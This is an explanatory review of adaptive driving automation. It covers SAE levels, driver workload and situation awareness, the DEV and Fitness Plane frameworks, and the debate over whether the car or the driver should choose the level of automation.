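# Adaptive driving automation: matching the level of automation to the driver and the road

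## Driving automation, driver state and what "adaptive" means

Adaptive driving automation changes how much of the driving it does during a trip, depending on the driver's condition, the demands of the road, or both. For example, it might take over the steering when the driver looks down at a phone and give it back when the driver looks up. The subject belongs to human factors, the study of how people work with machines. Adaptive automation depends on features that can do part of the driving and sensors that estimate the driver's state.

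### What the driver does at each level

Engineers and regulators usually describe driving automation using a scale of six levels from SAE International, a standards body for the vehicle industries. Its one-page chart, *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2021), sets out what the person in the driver's seat has to do at each level.

| SAE level | What the car's features do | What the person must do |
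|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warn, or step in for a moment, as automatic emergency braking does | Drive |
| 1 | Steer or control speed, but not both | Do the rest of the driving and supervise constantly |
| 2 | Steer and control speed at the same time | Supervise constantly, and steer, brake or accelerate as needed |
| 3 | Drive in limited conditions, such as a traffic jam | Take over when the car issues a request |
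| 4 | Drive in limited conditions, with no need for anyone to take over | Nothing while those conditions hold |
| 5 | Drive everywhere, in all conditions | Nothing |

The largest change for the driver is from Level 2 to Level 3. At Level 2 the person is still driving, in the chart's words, "even if your feet are off the pedals and you are not steering". At Level 3 the person is not driving and may do something else, but must be ready for a takeover request, the car's signal to resume control. At Level 4 the person no longer has to be ready, because the car brings itself to a safe state if nobody responds, for instance by parking. Every feature from Level 1 to Level 4 has an operational design domain, the road, speed and weather conditions in which its makers intend it to work.

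These domains can be narrow. Halin (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay Between the Driver, the Vehicle, and the Environment*, a doctoral thesis from the University of Liège, describes the first certified Level 3 system, which Mercedes-Benz launched in 2022. It worked on certain German highways at up to 60 km/h, a limit that rose to 95 km/h in 2025. Level 3 has since lost ground in Europe. According to electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026), Mercedes and BMW both concluded that it was expensive and usable in only a few situations. In November Padeanu (2026), in *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving*, reported that BMW was leaving it out of the revised 7 Series because of weak demand, but would continue developing it. In China, however, Volkswagen has begun Level 3 tests and wants to deliver cars in 2027, as Lambert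 (2026) reported in *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027*. For now, most people whose car both steers and controls its speed are using Level 2 and must supervise it.

People often speak of "a Level 2 car", as if the level were a property of the vehicle. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the full standard behind the chart, attaches levels to features instead, so the level at any moment depends on which features are on. ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), the international edition of the same text, has examples from which one can put together an ordinary commute:

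- The driver leaves home with everything off (Level 0).
- On a main road the driver turns on adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance to the car ahead (Level 1).
- On the highway the driver adds lane centering (Level 2).
- Traffic thickens, and a traffic-jam feature does all the driving (Level 3) until the jam clears and the driver has to resume.
- At the destination the driver gets out, and the empty car goes off to find a parking space (Level 4).

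Halin, Van Droogenbroeck and Devue (2025), in *Effects of Cognitive Distraction and Driving Environment Complexity on Adaptive Cruise Control*, use the term "operational level of automation" for the changing set of features in use. They argue that it matters more to a driver's daily safety than the static SAE level. Their criticism of the SAE level as static fits how people label cars better than it fits the standard's own text, but the term is still useful because it makes finer distinctions than the SAE levels do. Cruise control alone and lane centering alone are both Level 1, but the driver still has to steer with cruise control and use the pedals with lane centering.

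The levels also describe roles, which people do not always perform. The standard gives the example of a driver who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control. That person still has the role of driver but is neglecting it.

### Workload, awareness and long monitoring

Driver state is the driver's current condition as it affects driving. Halin divides it into drowsiness, distraction, mental workload, emotion and intoxication. No instrument measures drowsiness or workload directly, so a driver monitoring system estimates them from signs such as gaze and blinking, usually with a camera facing the driver.

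Mental workload is the ratio of the mental resources a person's current tasks require to those the person has available. It can rise because the road gets harder or because the driver's capacity shrinks, as it does with fatigue. Workload differs from cognitive distraction, which is attention taken from driving by thought or conversation. A phone call and a difficult junction both raise workload, but a driver concentrating on the junction is not distracted.

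People tend to perform best at a moderate workload. Overload occurs when demand exceeds the driver's capacity, as it can in dense city traffic or a sudden takeover, and it causes stress and worse driving. Underload occurs when the driver has too little to do, gets bored or tired, and becomes less vigilant. Halin associates it with monotonous highways and long periods of watching automation work. Underload can turn into overload within seconds when a driver who has had nothing to do for half an hour gets a takeover request and must find the hazard, choose a response and carry it out all at once.

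It is not settled how much automation lowers workload. Halin and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Vasta and Biondi that found no significant difference in mental workload between manual driving and Level 2. Vasta and Biondi suggested that workload might drop only in drivers with experience of automation, or after long use. If so, much research on driving automation uses simulator sessions that are too short to show the drop in novices.

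The evidence on situation awareness is more consistent. Situation awareness means knowing what is happening around you and what is about to happen. For a driver, that includes the distance to the car ahead, how fast the gap is closing, and whether the pedestrian at the curb is going to step out. It requires perception, attention and working memory, and it goes out of date quickly because traffic moves. A driver who is steering and braking updates it in the process, while one who is supervising the automation has to update it deliberately and faces no immediate penalty for letting it lapse.

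After long periods of supervision, drivers tend to lose situation awareness and may react more slowly when they have to step in. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem, where the loop is the cycle of perceiving, deciding and acting. When automation takes over the acting, the driver's perceiving and deciding tend to weaken too. The problem is not limited to cars. Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes (2012), in *Toward a Characterization of Adaptive Systems*, cite a meta-analysis by Wickens and colleagues on human work with automated systems in general. It found that higher degrees of automation improved performance but made the consequences worse when the automation failed, and that the operator's situation awareness influenced both effects.

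At Level 3, the driver is allowed to read or watch a film. Such a task can keep the driver from getting drowsy, but it also draws attention from the road, so the driver has to switch tasks and rebuild a picture of the traffic before taking the wheel. Halin describes the findings on the balance between these effects as sometimes contradictory.

### From Bainbridge to the car

Lisanne Bainbridge, a cognitive psychologist who had worked on industrial process control, described the underlying problem before any of these systems existed, in the classic 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation". Bainbridge argued that designers automate most of a job and leave the operator whatever they could not automate. The operator then has an exhausting monitoring job and no longer practices the old skills in daily work. Operators need more training than before because the remaining interventions are rare and crucial.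 Level 2 and Level 3 driving fit this description closely, except that ordinary drivers get almost no training in supervising automation.

One possible answer is to let the division of work change. Researchers developed this idea largely in aviation, where pilots already shared their work with autopilots. Feigh and colleagues cite William Rouse's 1988 framework for what was then called "adaptive aiding", and many later studies on whether the person or the machine should control the changes. Most of the resulting systems stayed experimental. Early sensors for a user's mental state were too cumbersome for field use, with many electrodes glued to the head and wired to computers. Adaptations that did not depend on measuring the pilot's mental state were easier to put into use. For example, alerting systems in modern airliners hold back minor warnings during takeoff and landing.

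Cars acquired the technology for adaptive automation one part at a time. Halin dates the first radar-based cruise control that could brake by itself to 1999, and the first camera-based driver monitoring to a 2006 Lexus. In 2018, General Motors combined the two kinds of technology in Super Cruise, which steers on mapped highways while an infrared camera checks that the driver is watching the road. Since July 2026, European Union rules have required every new car to have a distraction warning system, but not one that changes how driving is divided between the driver and the car.

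### Adaptive and adaptable automation

With adaptable automation, only the user changes the level. With adaptive automation, the system changes it. Two simulator experiments show the difference.

In the study by Halin and colleagues, 29 people drove a route through a small town and along a highway six times each, in a car with adaptive cruise control. The automation was adaptable because only the drivers chose when to turn it on or off, which they could do at any moment with buttons on the steering wheel. In *Adaptive automation*, by Cabrall, Janssen and de Winter (2018), 31 people steered a simulated car at a constant 70 km/h while an eye tracker followed their gaze. In one condition the automation was adaptive because it switched on and off without the participants asking. It took over the steering once they had looked away from the screen for 1.5 seconds, and gave it back once they had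 looked at the screen for a total of 4.5 seconds. A yellow bar on the dashboard notified them shortly before they got the steering back.

Some designs fall between adaptable and adaptive automation. Feigh and colleagues describe a distinction from 1985 between "emergency logic", in which the machine acts without consent, and "executive logic", in which it acts only with the operator's approval. A car that offers to turn on lane centering and waits for the driver to press a button follows executive logic. Adaptable automation takes time and attention that a busy driver may not have. Adaptive automation depends on reading the situation correctly, and a wrong reading can produce help that is useless or even dangerous.

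An adaptive system also needs a trigger, some rule for when to change the level. Cabrall and colleagues take over from earlier reviews a list of five kinds:

- Critical events. Something happens that calls for a different level whatever the driver is doing. When a jam clears, for instance, a Level 3 traffic-jam feature has reached the edge of its operational design domain, and the car issues a takeover request.
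- Operator performance. The car might turn on lane centering when the driver starts to weave. Volvo introduced a system in 2007 that looked for this sign, though it only suggested a break. Such measures stop working when the automation does the task in question: speed reveals nothing about a driver whose cruise control is holding it.
- Models of the operator. Software predicts the driver's condition without measuring it. It might estimate from the hour and the time at the wheel that the driver is probably getting drowsy, and offer more support on that basis.
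- Physiological measures. Heart rate and skin conductance tend to rise with workload, so a rise in both might lead the car to take over speed control. These signals are available whether the automation is on or off. Cabrall and colleagues count eye movements here too, which makes their own experiment an example; Halin classes gaze as behavior.
- Combinations. The car might take the steering only if the driver is looking away and the car is also drifting toward the edge of the lane. Halin, Devue and Van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *DEV*, propose a broader combination that sets the operational level from the driver, the road and the vehicle together.

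This list sorts triggers by method. Feigh and colleagues sort them by whether they concern the operator, the system, the environment, the task, or time and place. The two schemes overlap. For example, a sudden downpour would be a critical event in the first and an environmental trigger in the second.

Feigh and colleagues also point out that an adaptive system needs rules for how long a change lasts and when it ends, as well as for when it starts. Earlier work had covered duration and ending much less, although unexpected autopilot disengagements had contributed to aircraft accidents. The gaze experiment handled this with two thresholds. The automation took over the steering after 1.5 seconds of inattention but returned it only after 4.5 seconds of attention, and the software ignored blinks and quick glances in between. With a single short threshold in both directions, a driver looking back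 and forth between the road and a CD player could have gained and lost the steering every few seconds.

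## The case for setting the level by driver and road together

During a trip, the driver may get tired or receive a message, traffic may get heavier, rain may start, and the car's features may work better on some stretches of road than on others. If the best division of work between driver and car depends on all of these, a level of automation fixed at the start will be wrong for part of the trip, and a level based only on the driver or only on the road will sometimes be wrong too.

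### Why one level does not suit a whole trip

A driver's capacity can drop within seconds. In *How to navigate the intermediate levels of vehicle automation?*, van Nes, Christoph and van Schagen (2025) point out that texting, fatigue, pain or strong emotion can make someone unfit to drive partway through a trip. How fit the driver needs to be depends on the road. Their paper builds on a model by Ray Fuller, in which driving errors occur when the task demands more than the driver can manage. A slightly tired driver may have plenty of capacity to spare on an empty highway and too little at a busy junction ten minutes later.

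The automation's competence also varies. In *Towards self-aware vehicle automation for improved usability and safer automation mediation*, De Campos, Knauss and colleagues (2024) scored it for the Level 2 system in a prototype car. Each stretch of road starts with a score of 5, which they multiply by a coefficient for each condition. A main highway has a coefficient of 1, heavy rain 0.75, a sharp curve 0.5, and a roundabout or an urban road 0. A straight highway in clear weather therefore scores 5. Heavy rain lowers the score to 3.75, just under the team's standard threshold of 3.76 for treating the automation as available. Heavy rain on a sharp curve lowers it to 1.875.

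These coefficients are based partly on engineering judgment and partly on data from one 60 km route in Sweden. The team set the coefficient for urban roads to zero because it considered using the system in town unsafe, although drivers could sometimes switch it on there. The exact values therefore can't be assumed to hold for other cars, but the general point is hard to dispute because every such feature has an operational design domain.

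Choosing the level of automation requires considering both the driver's state and the road. If a camera detects that the driver is getting drowsy on a well-marked highway, the car could take over more of the driving, at least until the driver can stop for a rest. On a road under repair with no visible lane markings, the same driver-assistance features may not work, so the car has to wake the driver or stop. The road alone is not enough to set the level either, because an alert driver on the well-marked highway may need no help at all.

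This establishes that the best level varies, but leaves open whether a car can find that level, whether the gain is worth the disruption of changing, and who should choose. In the simulator study by Halin and colleagues, for example, the drivers varied the level themselves by switching cruise control on and off. The case for having the car choose also assumes that drivers often misjudge their own state or are too busy to act on it. This seems most plausible for distraction, since someone absorbed in a message is in a bad position to notice that they are distracted.

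### Does more automation relieve the driver?

The case also assumes that raising the level of automation helps a driver who has too much to do. The evidence for this depends a lot on how much the automation does and how researchers measure workload.

De Winter, Happee and colleagues (2014) reviewed simulator and on-road studies in *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving on workload*. Across 32 studies, drivers rated their workload on average at 43.5 out of 100 when driving manually, 38.6 with adaptive cruise control, and 22.7 with automation of both steering and speed. In 12 studies where drivers also did tasks on an in-car screen at their own pace, they completed 12% more tasks with adaptive cruise control than in manual driving, and 161% more when the car also steered. The increase was probably so much larger with automated steering because people who steer have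 to look at the road and make corrections at least every three seconds or so, which leaves little time for anything else.

A newer meta-analysis, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025), found much less reduction in workload. It combined 41 studies with 1,482 participants and compared manual driving with Level 2 only. Across the 26 samples with workload data, the average difference was 0.04 (95% confidence interval −0.08 to 0.15) on a standardized scale where 0.2 counts as small. Even a small average benefit is therefore unlikely.

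The two reviews may differ because De Winter and colleagues based their workload average only on self-ratings, and their "highly automated" category included systems that did not require the driver to watch the road. At Level 2, the driver stops steering but has to supervise, which is also work. If this explanation is right, automation reduces workload mostly when it also removes the duty to supervise.

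The average in the newer analysis also hides some variation:

- Self-ratings leaned toward lower workload with automation (0.23), but the difference was not statistically significant.
- Physiological measures showed essentially no difference (−0.03).
- Behavioral measures, nearly all of them reaction-time tests, pointed to slightly higher workload with automation (−0.13). This is hard to interpret, because bored drivers also react slowly.
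- In five studies, drivers had a second task to do in both modes. Here they rated their workload clearly lower with automation (0.58). In the twelve studies without a second task, there was no significant difference.

Drivers with a second task reported that the automation helped, which is the best support here for relieving an overloaded driver. But this result comes from only five studies, and a driver who feels less loaded may not be watching the road. Vasta and Biondi tested whether age, sex, type of measure, and simulator or real road changed the result. They did not test the effect of road difficulty, so we can't tell from their average whether automation relieves drivers in heavy traffic.

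Their findings on attention are less ambiguous. With Level 2 switched on, drivers looked less at the road and more at other things, a medium-sized effect (0.51) with no sign of publication bias. They also did more non-driving tasks, but mainly in three simulator samples. On real roads the difference was small and not significant, although in many of those studies a researcher was watching or phones were restricted. An adaptive system that raises the level because the driver has looked away might therefore encourage the driver to look away for longer.

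Automation frees up drivers' attention, and safety depends on where that attention goes, so looking around more is not always harmful. In the studies that de Winter and colleagues reviewed, drivers with automation could be more aware of their surroundings than manual drivers if they had instructions or a reason to look for objects. They were less aware if they did non-driving tasks instead.

A meta-analysis of 18 experiments in fields such as process control and aviation found that, with more automation, performance tended to be better while everything worked but worse when the automation failed. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average rank correlation between the amount of automation and performance was 0.51 in the 16 experiments that measured routine performance, and −0.34 in the nine that measured how people coped when the automation failed and they had to do the task by hand. The drop was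 steepest between automation that only analyzes information and automation that also selects actions (−0.90), though that figure comes from just two experiments. Cruise control and lane centering both select actions and carry them out, so they are in the riskier group.

If every increase in automation improves performance in routine driving but worsens it when something fails, the best level depends on how likely a failure is at each point on the road. This is an argument for changing the level during the drive. But a driver who has just spent half an hour supervising a highly automated car may be less prepared for the difficult stretch where the car lowers the level again.

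### The DEV framework

The most explicit attempt to put the driver, the road and the car into one scheme is the DEV framework by Halin and colleagues, named for driver, environment and vehicle. It is a proposal, and nobody has built a system that runs on it. It uses three indexes, each from 0 to 1:

- The driver involvement index (DII) is the share of the driver's cognitive, perceptual and physical resources that is available for driving. At 1 the driver can do the whole task, and at 0 the driver can't contribute. It depends on the driver's state and partly on willingness, since a fully awake person may simply not feel like driving. The driver involvement deficit is DID = 1 − DII.
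- The environment complexity index (ECI) is the share of those resources that the driver would need to drive safely in the current conditions.
- The vehicle engagement index (VEI) is the share of automation resources available for driving. It falls when the car leaves the operational design domain of one of its features. Only a Level 5 car can reach 1. The vehicle engagement deficit is VED = 1 − VEI.

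For a road of fixed complexity, Halin and colleagues then define the cumulative deficit:

CD = VED + DID − 1

Replacing the deficits with the indexes gives CD = 1 − (VEI + DII), which is easier to interpret. The 1 is the whole driving task, and the bracket is what the car and driver can do between them. They have resources to spare when CD is negative, but when it is positive they can't cover the task even if they cooperate perfectly.

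A car with few usable features on the current road might have a VED of 0.6. With an attentive driver whose DID is 0.3, CD is 0.6 + 0.3 − 1 = −0.1. If the driver gets distracted and DID rises to 0.7, CD rises to 0.3. The table also includes a road where more of the features work and VED is 0.2. All values are invented for illustration.

| | Few features work (VED 0.6) | Most features work (VED 0.2) |
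|---|---|---|
| Attentive driver (DID 0.3) | −0.1 | −0.5 |
| Distracted driver (DID 0.7) | +0.3 | −0.1 |

With the attentive driver and few features, the car can use any operational level from no automation up to the limit that VEI sets, and the formula doesn't determine which. Halin and colleagues cite other researchers who would keep the driver as involved as possible. They add that the car should also use its features where they reduce risk, without making the driver disengage. In this example the driver can do more of the task than the car can, so it would be sensible to let the driver drive with some assistance. But the margin is only 0.1, so the car should also monitor the driver for any further loss of attention.

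No level is good enough for the distracted driver when few features are usable. VEI already includes everything the automation could contribute, so switching on more features can't bring CD below zero. The driver's DID has to fall below 0.4, so the car should first try to get the driver's attention back. If this fails, DEV calls for measures such as a safety stop like those Level 4 cars perform. A car with so few usable features may not be able to do this well, because finding a safe place to pull over is much harder than braking to a halt in a live lane. Van Nes and colleagues argue that the real task is to prevent this situation.

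The same distracted driver is much less of a problem on the road where most features work. CD there is −0.1, and the car should do most of the driving. CD is also −0.1 for the attentive driver with few features, but that driver should do most of the driving. So CD shows whether total capacity is enough, but choosing a level also requires knowing how much of that capacity comes from the driver and how much from the car.

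### Where the sum goes wrong

Adding the driver's resources to the car's makes sense if the two cover different parts of the task. With adaptive cruise control, for example, the car keeps its distance while the driver steers and watches for hazards. But the total can be misleading if both fall short on the same part. A car might keep its lane and distance but not reliably detect pedestrians, while its driver looks at a phone and glances up just often enough to steer. Their combined resources could then exceed what the task requires, even though neither can be relied on to notice a child at the curb.

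Van Nes and colleagues propose a similar scheme without the sum, called the Driver/Automation Fitness Plane. It plots the fitness of the driver against the fitness of the automation, and requires at least one of them to be fit to drive:

- If both are fit, the driver can choose who drives.
- If only the driver is fit, the driver should drive.
- If only the automation is fit, it should take over or offer to.
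- If neither is fit, the car should come to a safe stop.

Halin notes that the Fitness Plane resembles the DEV diagram, but the two can give different results. Suppose a driver and a car each score 0.6. DEV gives a CD of −0.2, which is acceptable. But if 0.6 is too low for either to drive alone, under the Fitness Plane the car must stop. The Fitness Plane seems safer when the driver and the car have the same weaknesses, while DEV better describes ordinary assisted driving, in which neither does the whole job. To choose between them, a car would need information about which parts of the task each can handle, which a single score for each doesn't provide.

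A second problem is that the formula leaves out complexity. It compares the combined resources with 1, however easy the road is. For a slightly tired driver with a DID of 0.1 in an old car with no automation and a VED of 1, CD is +0.1, which would make ordinary manual driving on an empty road unacceptable. If the passenger in a Level 4 car is asleep, DID is 1, so CD equals VED, which is above 0 for anything short of Level 5. This also counts as too dangerous under the formula, although at Level 4 nobody has to be ready to take over.

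Halin and colleagues present the formula as a simplified first step, so these cases are more a sign that it is unfinished than evidence against the idea. Their definition of complexity suggests a partial fix. If the empty road has an ECI of 0.3, a driver with a DII of 0.9 has three times the resources needed and can drive without help. The fix doesn't cover the car, because ECI describes how hard the road is for a person. Worn lane markings on a quiet country road barely affect a human driver, but they can disable lane centering.

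Third, the terms are not independent. As the findings on gaze suggest, switching on automation can make the driver less attentive and so raise DID. A modest drop in attention would use up the margin of 0.1 in the example. Halin and colleagues acknowledge that more automation may reduce driver involvement, but the formula takes DID as given. A working system would have to predict how the driver will react to the new level as well as measure the driver's state under the old one.

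None of the indexes can yet be computed reliably. For DID, Halin and colleagues suggest a weighted average of the five components of driver state. Equal weights would be dangerous, because a driver who is sound asleep but otherwise fine would score 1 on drowsiness and 0 on the other four, for a DID of only 0.2. The worst component must be able to override the others, much as a single coefficient of 0 brings the whole score to 0 in the system by De Campos and colleagues.

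They also suggest using the theory of Minimum Required Attention, in which drivers count as attentive if they take in enough information for the current demands of driving. This avoids the averaging problem, and it doesn't penalize a driver for a quick look at the radio on an empty road. But it builds the demands of the road into the measure of the driver, so if the system also adjusted for ECI, it could count the same difficulty twice.

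ECI is the furthest from being usable. Counting objects doesn't work, because a group of people chatting on the sidewalk may matter less than one pedestrian walking toward a crosswalk. Halin calls the environment "the most overlooked component" of the three and says it is still unclear how to quantify its complexity. The thesis includes a method for estimating the weather from a car's camera images, but weather is only one part of complexity. VEI is probably the easiest to estimate, since the car can check its own sensors and a map, but the coefficients for the Swedish prototype describe only that system.

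### Complex roads: relieve the driver or involve the driver?

Even with perfect measurements, researchers would have to decide what the car should do when the road gets difficult. One answer is to relieve the driver. Cabrall and colleagues describe this as a standard use of adaptive automation, in which the system takes over some or all of a manual task when the person doing it has a high workload. This follows from Fuller's model, because reducing the demand of driving can keep it from exceeding the driver's capability.

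In DEV, by contrast, Halin and colleagues suggest that handing more of the driving to the car may add little risk on simple roads, but that "greater driver involvement may become necessary" as complexity rises. They don't report an experiment that tests this. The argument for it is that automation is often least reliable on complex roads. In the Swedish prototype, the coefficient was 0 for urban roads, roundabouts and turns from one road onto another, where a driver is also likely to be busy. If the car took over there to relieve the driver, it would be driving where it is less capable than the driver.

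Some evidence also suggests that weak automation doesn't provide much relief on hard roads. In interviews for *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta*, Tesla owners said that Autopilot reduced their workload on highways. They reported a higher workload with FSD Beta, an early test version of software that also drove on city streets, than with Autopilot, because they had to supervise it constantly and be ready for a mistake at any time. These owners were technically minded early adopters describing their own experience, and the software has changed since. Still, their accounts fit the idea that supervising unreliable automation can be harder than supervising automation that rarely fails.

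I think much of the conflict comes from using "complex" for two different things.

 A road can be hard for the driver, hard for the automation, or both:

- Stop-and-go traffic on a highway is tiring for a person but can be well within the abilities of a traffic-jam feature. Here the car should relieve the driver.
- A quiet country road with worn lane markings is easy for a person and hard for lane centering. Here the driver should drive.
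- A busy roundabout in heavy rain is hard for both, and the two prescriptions really do conflict.

In the hardest case, the driver is overloaded and the automation can't be trusted with more of the driving. Rather than change the level, it may be better for the car to reduce the demands on the driver by slowing down or holding back phone calls. It might also take over one part of the task that it can still do well, such as keeping a safe distance, and leave the rest to the driver.

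The car also has to start early when it needs the driver to be more involved. Someone who has spent twenty minutes half-watching an automated car needs time to work out what the traffic is doing. The car would have to bring the driver back before it reaches the roundabout, while the road is still easy, even though the driver's current state and the current road would both suggest keeping the same level of automation. A system that sets the level by driver and road together therefore has to forecast the road ahead as well as assess current conditions.

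## The case for fixed levels and for leaving the choice to the driver

Some researchers don't want the car to choose its own level of automation. One group wants a simple, stable division of work in which either the person or the machine drives, with as little as possible in between. Another group accepts that the level should change during a trip but wants the driver to change it. Both groups, like supporters of adaptive automation, worry that a driver who has stopped paying attention may suddenly have to act.

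### The cliff-edge principle

Young and Stanton (2023), in *To automate or not to automate*, argue that designers should hold automation back until it can take over a whole task with perfect reliability. Manufacturers usually introduce each new level as soon as the technology allows, so the driver's share of the work shrinks one step at a time. Young and Stanton call their alternative the cliff-edge principle, because the driver stays in active control until the automation takes over the whole task and human involvement drops to zero.

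Their case builds on Bainbridge's argument that automation leaves people with a monitoring job and takes away their practice. They add the psychologist James Reason's 1987 point that automation works best in situations where people need it least. They also draw on the design researcher Donald Norman, who blamed automation that works well enough for people to rely on it but not well enough to work alone. If this is right, a Level 2 system can become more dangerous as it improves, because a driver who has to correct the steering once a month has much less reason to stay alert than one who has to correct it every few minutes.

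The principle still allows some automation in a car that a person drives. Young and Stanton accept systems for subtasks that need little conscious control or exceed human limits, such as stability control. They also accept safety systems that stay in the background until an emergency. Automatic emergency braking is one such system, and there is good evidence for it. Halin cites a comparison of American cars from 2010 to 2014 in which it reduced front-to-rear crashes by 43%. Young and Stanton object to automation that takes over only part of a task that drivers control consciously, such as keeping a safe distance.

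Young and Stanton's main example is adaptive cruise control. Part of the original case for it was that rear-end collisions make up more than a quarter of all road collisions, which suggests that drivers have trouble judging how fast they are closing on the car ahead. Young and Stanton would help drivers make that judgment but let them control the speed. The same radar could display the distance to the car ahead or warn that the gap is closing, and if the radar failed, the driver would already be in control. They acknowledge that giving drivers information can also have side effects. In an earlier simulator study of a system that improved drivers' vision, drivers changed their behavior in ways that could cancel the safety benefit.

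Mica Endsley, known for her work on situation awareness, has a milder rule. According to Young and Stanton, she advises designers to automate only where necessary and at the lowest possible level. She reasons that automation that gathers information does more for situation awareness than automation that selects or carries out actions. The meta-analysis of 18 experiments discussed earlier is consistent with this view.

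Endsley's rule doesn't require the level to stay the same, though. On a given highway, the lowest level that meets the need might be no automation for an alert driver and lane centering for a drowsy one. A car following the rule would then have to change level if its driver became drowsy during a trip. Halin and colleagues cite both Endsley and the cliff-edge principle as reasons for adaptive automation, which would switch features on only when they help. An argument from Endsley's rule to a fixed level would also have to show that changing level does more harm than good, or that a car can't tell when a driver needs help.

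### The cost of waiting

The main objection to the cliff-edge principle is that people will die while designers wait. Young and Stanton discuss a 2017 study in which Kalra and Groves of the RAND Corporation estimated from models that automated vehicles only slightly safer than human drivers could save hundreds of thousands of lives over 15 to 30 years. Young and Stanton reply that such estimates may leave out the harm from drivers losing attention and skill. They add that the sensors can help drivers in the meantime, through warnings and advice.

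This reply is reasonable for automation that needs a supervisor. It is weaker for automation that never needs a person to take over, because there is no supervisor whose attention could lapse. Such a system is worth using if it is safer than the people it replaces, even if it isn't perfectly reliable. Young and Stanton expected cars to need a human fallback for several decades. But driverless taxis already carry passengers in parts of some cities, so the forecast was too pessimistic, at least for limited areas.

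A stable division of work is also harder to maintain when automation is ready in some places but not others. Suppose a car can drive itself without supervision on the highway but not in town. Even under a strict version of the cliff-edge principle, the driver would drive to the highway, hand over everything, and take over again at the exit. The level would still change during the trip, but the driver would never have to supervise, which people do badly. Having only two states would also make it easier for the driver to know who is driving, which can be unclear in a car with several partial features.

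### Delegation: the driver as supervisor

Supporters of adaptable automation accept partial automation but want the person to decide how much to use. They usually argue that people feel more confident and in control when they make the changes themselves, and that the machine becomes more predictable. Thropp, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2018), in *Calibrating Adaptable Automation to Individuals*, argue that adaptable automation could also increase trust and acceptance if designers account for differences between people. They studied whether a person's ability to control their attention affects the level of automation they prefer.

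The most developed version of this view treats the use of automation as delegation, like a manager giving work to an employee. In *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation*, Miller and Parasuraman expected delegation to improve situation awareness and overall performance and to balance mental workload. They modeled it on a sports team's playbook. A coach can name a play, and the players fill in the details because they all know what the play involves. Similarly, an operator could give the automation a broad task or specify individual steps.

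Miller, in *Delegation Architectures*, writes that the supervisor in such a relationship must keep responsibility for the outcome and enough authority to match it. This may be the best argument against letting the car choose the level of automation. At Level 2 the driver is responsible for what the car does, so a car that changes the level without asking makes the driver responsible for an arrangement they didn't choose.

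Delegating a task doesn't mean giving up all control over it. Miller (2005), in *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, distinguishes seven grades of authority. Despite the word "adaptive" in the title, it is the operator who decides how much to delegate. Miller's examples involve uncrewed aircraft, but the grades also apply to a lane change on a highway:

| Authority | What the car could do |
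|---|---|
| Full | Change lanes without telling the driver |
| Inform | Change lanes and report it, with no chance for the driver to stop it |
| Override | Announce the lane change and go ahead unless the driver stops it |
| Approval | Propose the lane change and carry it out once the driver agrees |
| Recommend | Suggest the lane change and leave the driver to decide on it and on who does it |
| Monitor | Comment on the driver's own plan, for instance by warning of a car in the blind spot |
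| None | Nothing |

A driver could choose different levels of automation for different tasks, such as letting the car control following distance on its own but requiring the driver's approval for lane changes. Giving the car more authority reduces the driver's work. A driver who has to approve every action may get little relief.

Researchers developed these ideas mainly for people controlling uncrewed vehicles. Calhoun and colleagues, for example, built an interface that let pilots move between four control modes during a mission, from manual control to high-level "plays". According to *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, the results were promising, and participants wanted more flexibility, including the option to use several modes within one task.

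Delegation is harder in driving for at least two reasons. First, drivers have less time. In one of Miller's prototypes, an operator could create a plan for several aircraft with as few as five selections, which is quick for planning a mission in advance but too slow for a driver approaching a roundabout. Second, a supervisor has to know what the subordinate can and can't do. Halin and colleagues cite research showing that drivers often don't know the limits of their car's automation, and they note that marketing can make this worse by exaggerating the automation's abilities.

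One of Miller's methods could partly reconcile the two sides. In delegation by policy, the supervisor states priorities in advance to cover situations that are hard to foresee. Before setting off, a driver might tell the car to take over the steering on the highway whenever they look away for two seconds, but never to do so in town. The car would make the changes, as in adaptive automation, but it would follow instructions the driver gave while still attentive. The car would still have to detect the distraction correctly, and the driver would have to understand what they were agreeing to.

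### What making the choice costs

Supporters of adaptive automation reply that it spares a busy driver the work of managing the level, and they can cite more evidence. *Teaming with Technology*, Johnson's meta-analysis of studies mostly outside driving, found that adaptive automation reduced workload and moderately improved performance and safety.

An experiment shows the trade-off, although it varied the steering and not the level of automation. Melman, Weijerman and colleagues (2022), in *Should Steering Settings be Changed by the Driver or by the Vehicle*, had 24 people aged 22 to 30 drive a simulated car at a fixed 100 km/h. The steering had a less sensitive setting, which suits straight roads, and one twice as sensitive, which suits sharp curves. Everyone drove with each setting fixed, with the car switching automatically at preset places, and with a button to switch settings themselves.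 When they had the button, an arrow on the dashboard advised them to switch at the same places as the automatic system.

On curves, lane-keeping was better with the automatic system than with the button, and drivers said it took less effort. Since the arrow showed drivers when to switch, the difference probably came more from the work or timing of switching than from not knowing which setting was better. Each change took 3.5 seconds, during which the car traveled about 97 meters. The automatic system started 100 meters before the curves, so it finished just before them, but a driver who pressed the button at the first bend would have been well into the curves when the change finished.

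Even so, many drivers ranked the automatic system low, and a system that improves driving may still do little for safety if drivers turn it off. The automatic system's task was also unusually easy, because the researchers had chosen the switching points for a road they knew in advance. A real adaptive system has to work out when to switch. Melman and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which machine-initiated changes led to higher workload and lower preference ratings than changes people made themselves, because participants found the machine's criteria confusing or inappropriate. But participants who could choose the level themselves often picked the highest one, which left them with little to do, the condition that the cliff-edge principle is meant to prevent.

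People can also misjudge when they need help. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025), participants chose uncrewed vehicles for missions with advice from an imperfect automated aid. When they could choose how much of the aid's reasoning to see, they asked for the fuller version on 41% of missions. They asked for it more often when a mission seemed difficult, but not when a mistake would have worse consequences for them. Having the choice didn't make them better at telling good advice from bad. This is only weak evidence against user choice, because the fuller version didn't improve accuracy in these experiments even when participants had no choice about seeing it, so choosing well could have made little difference.

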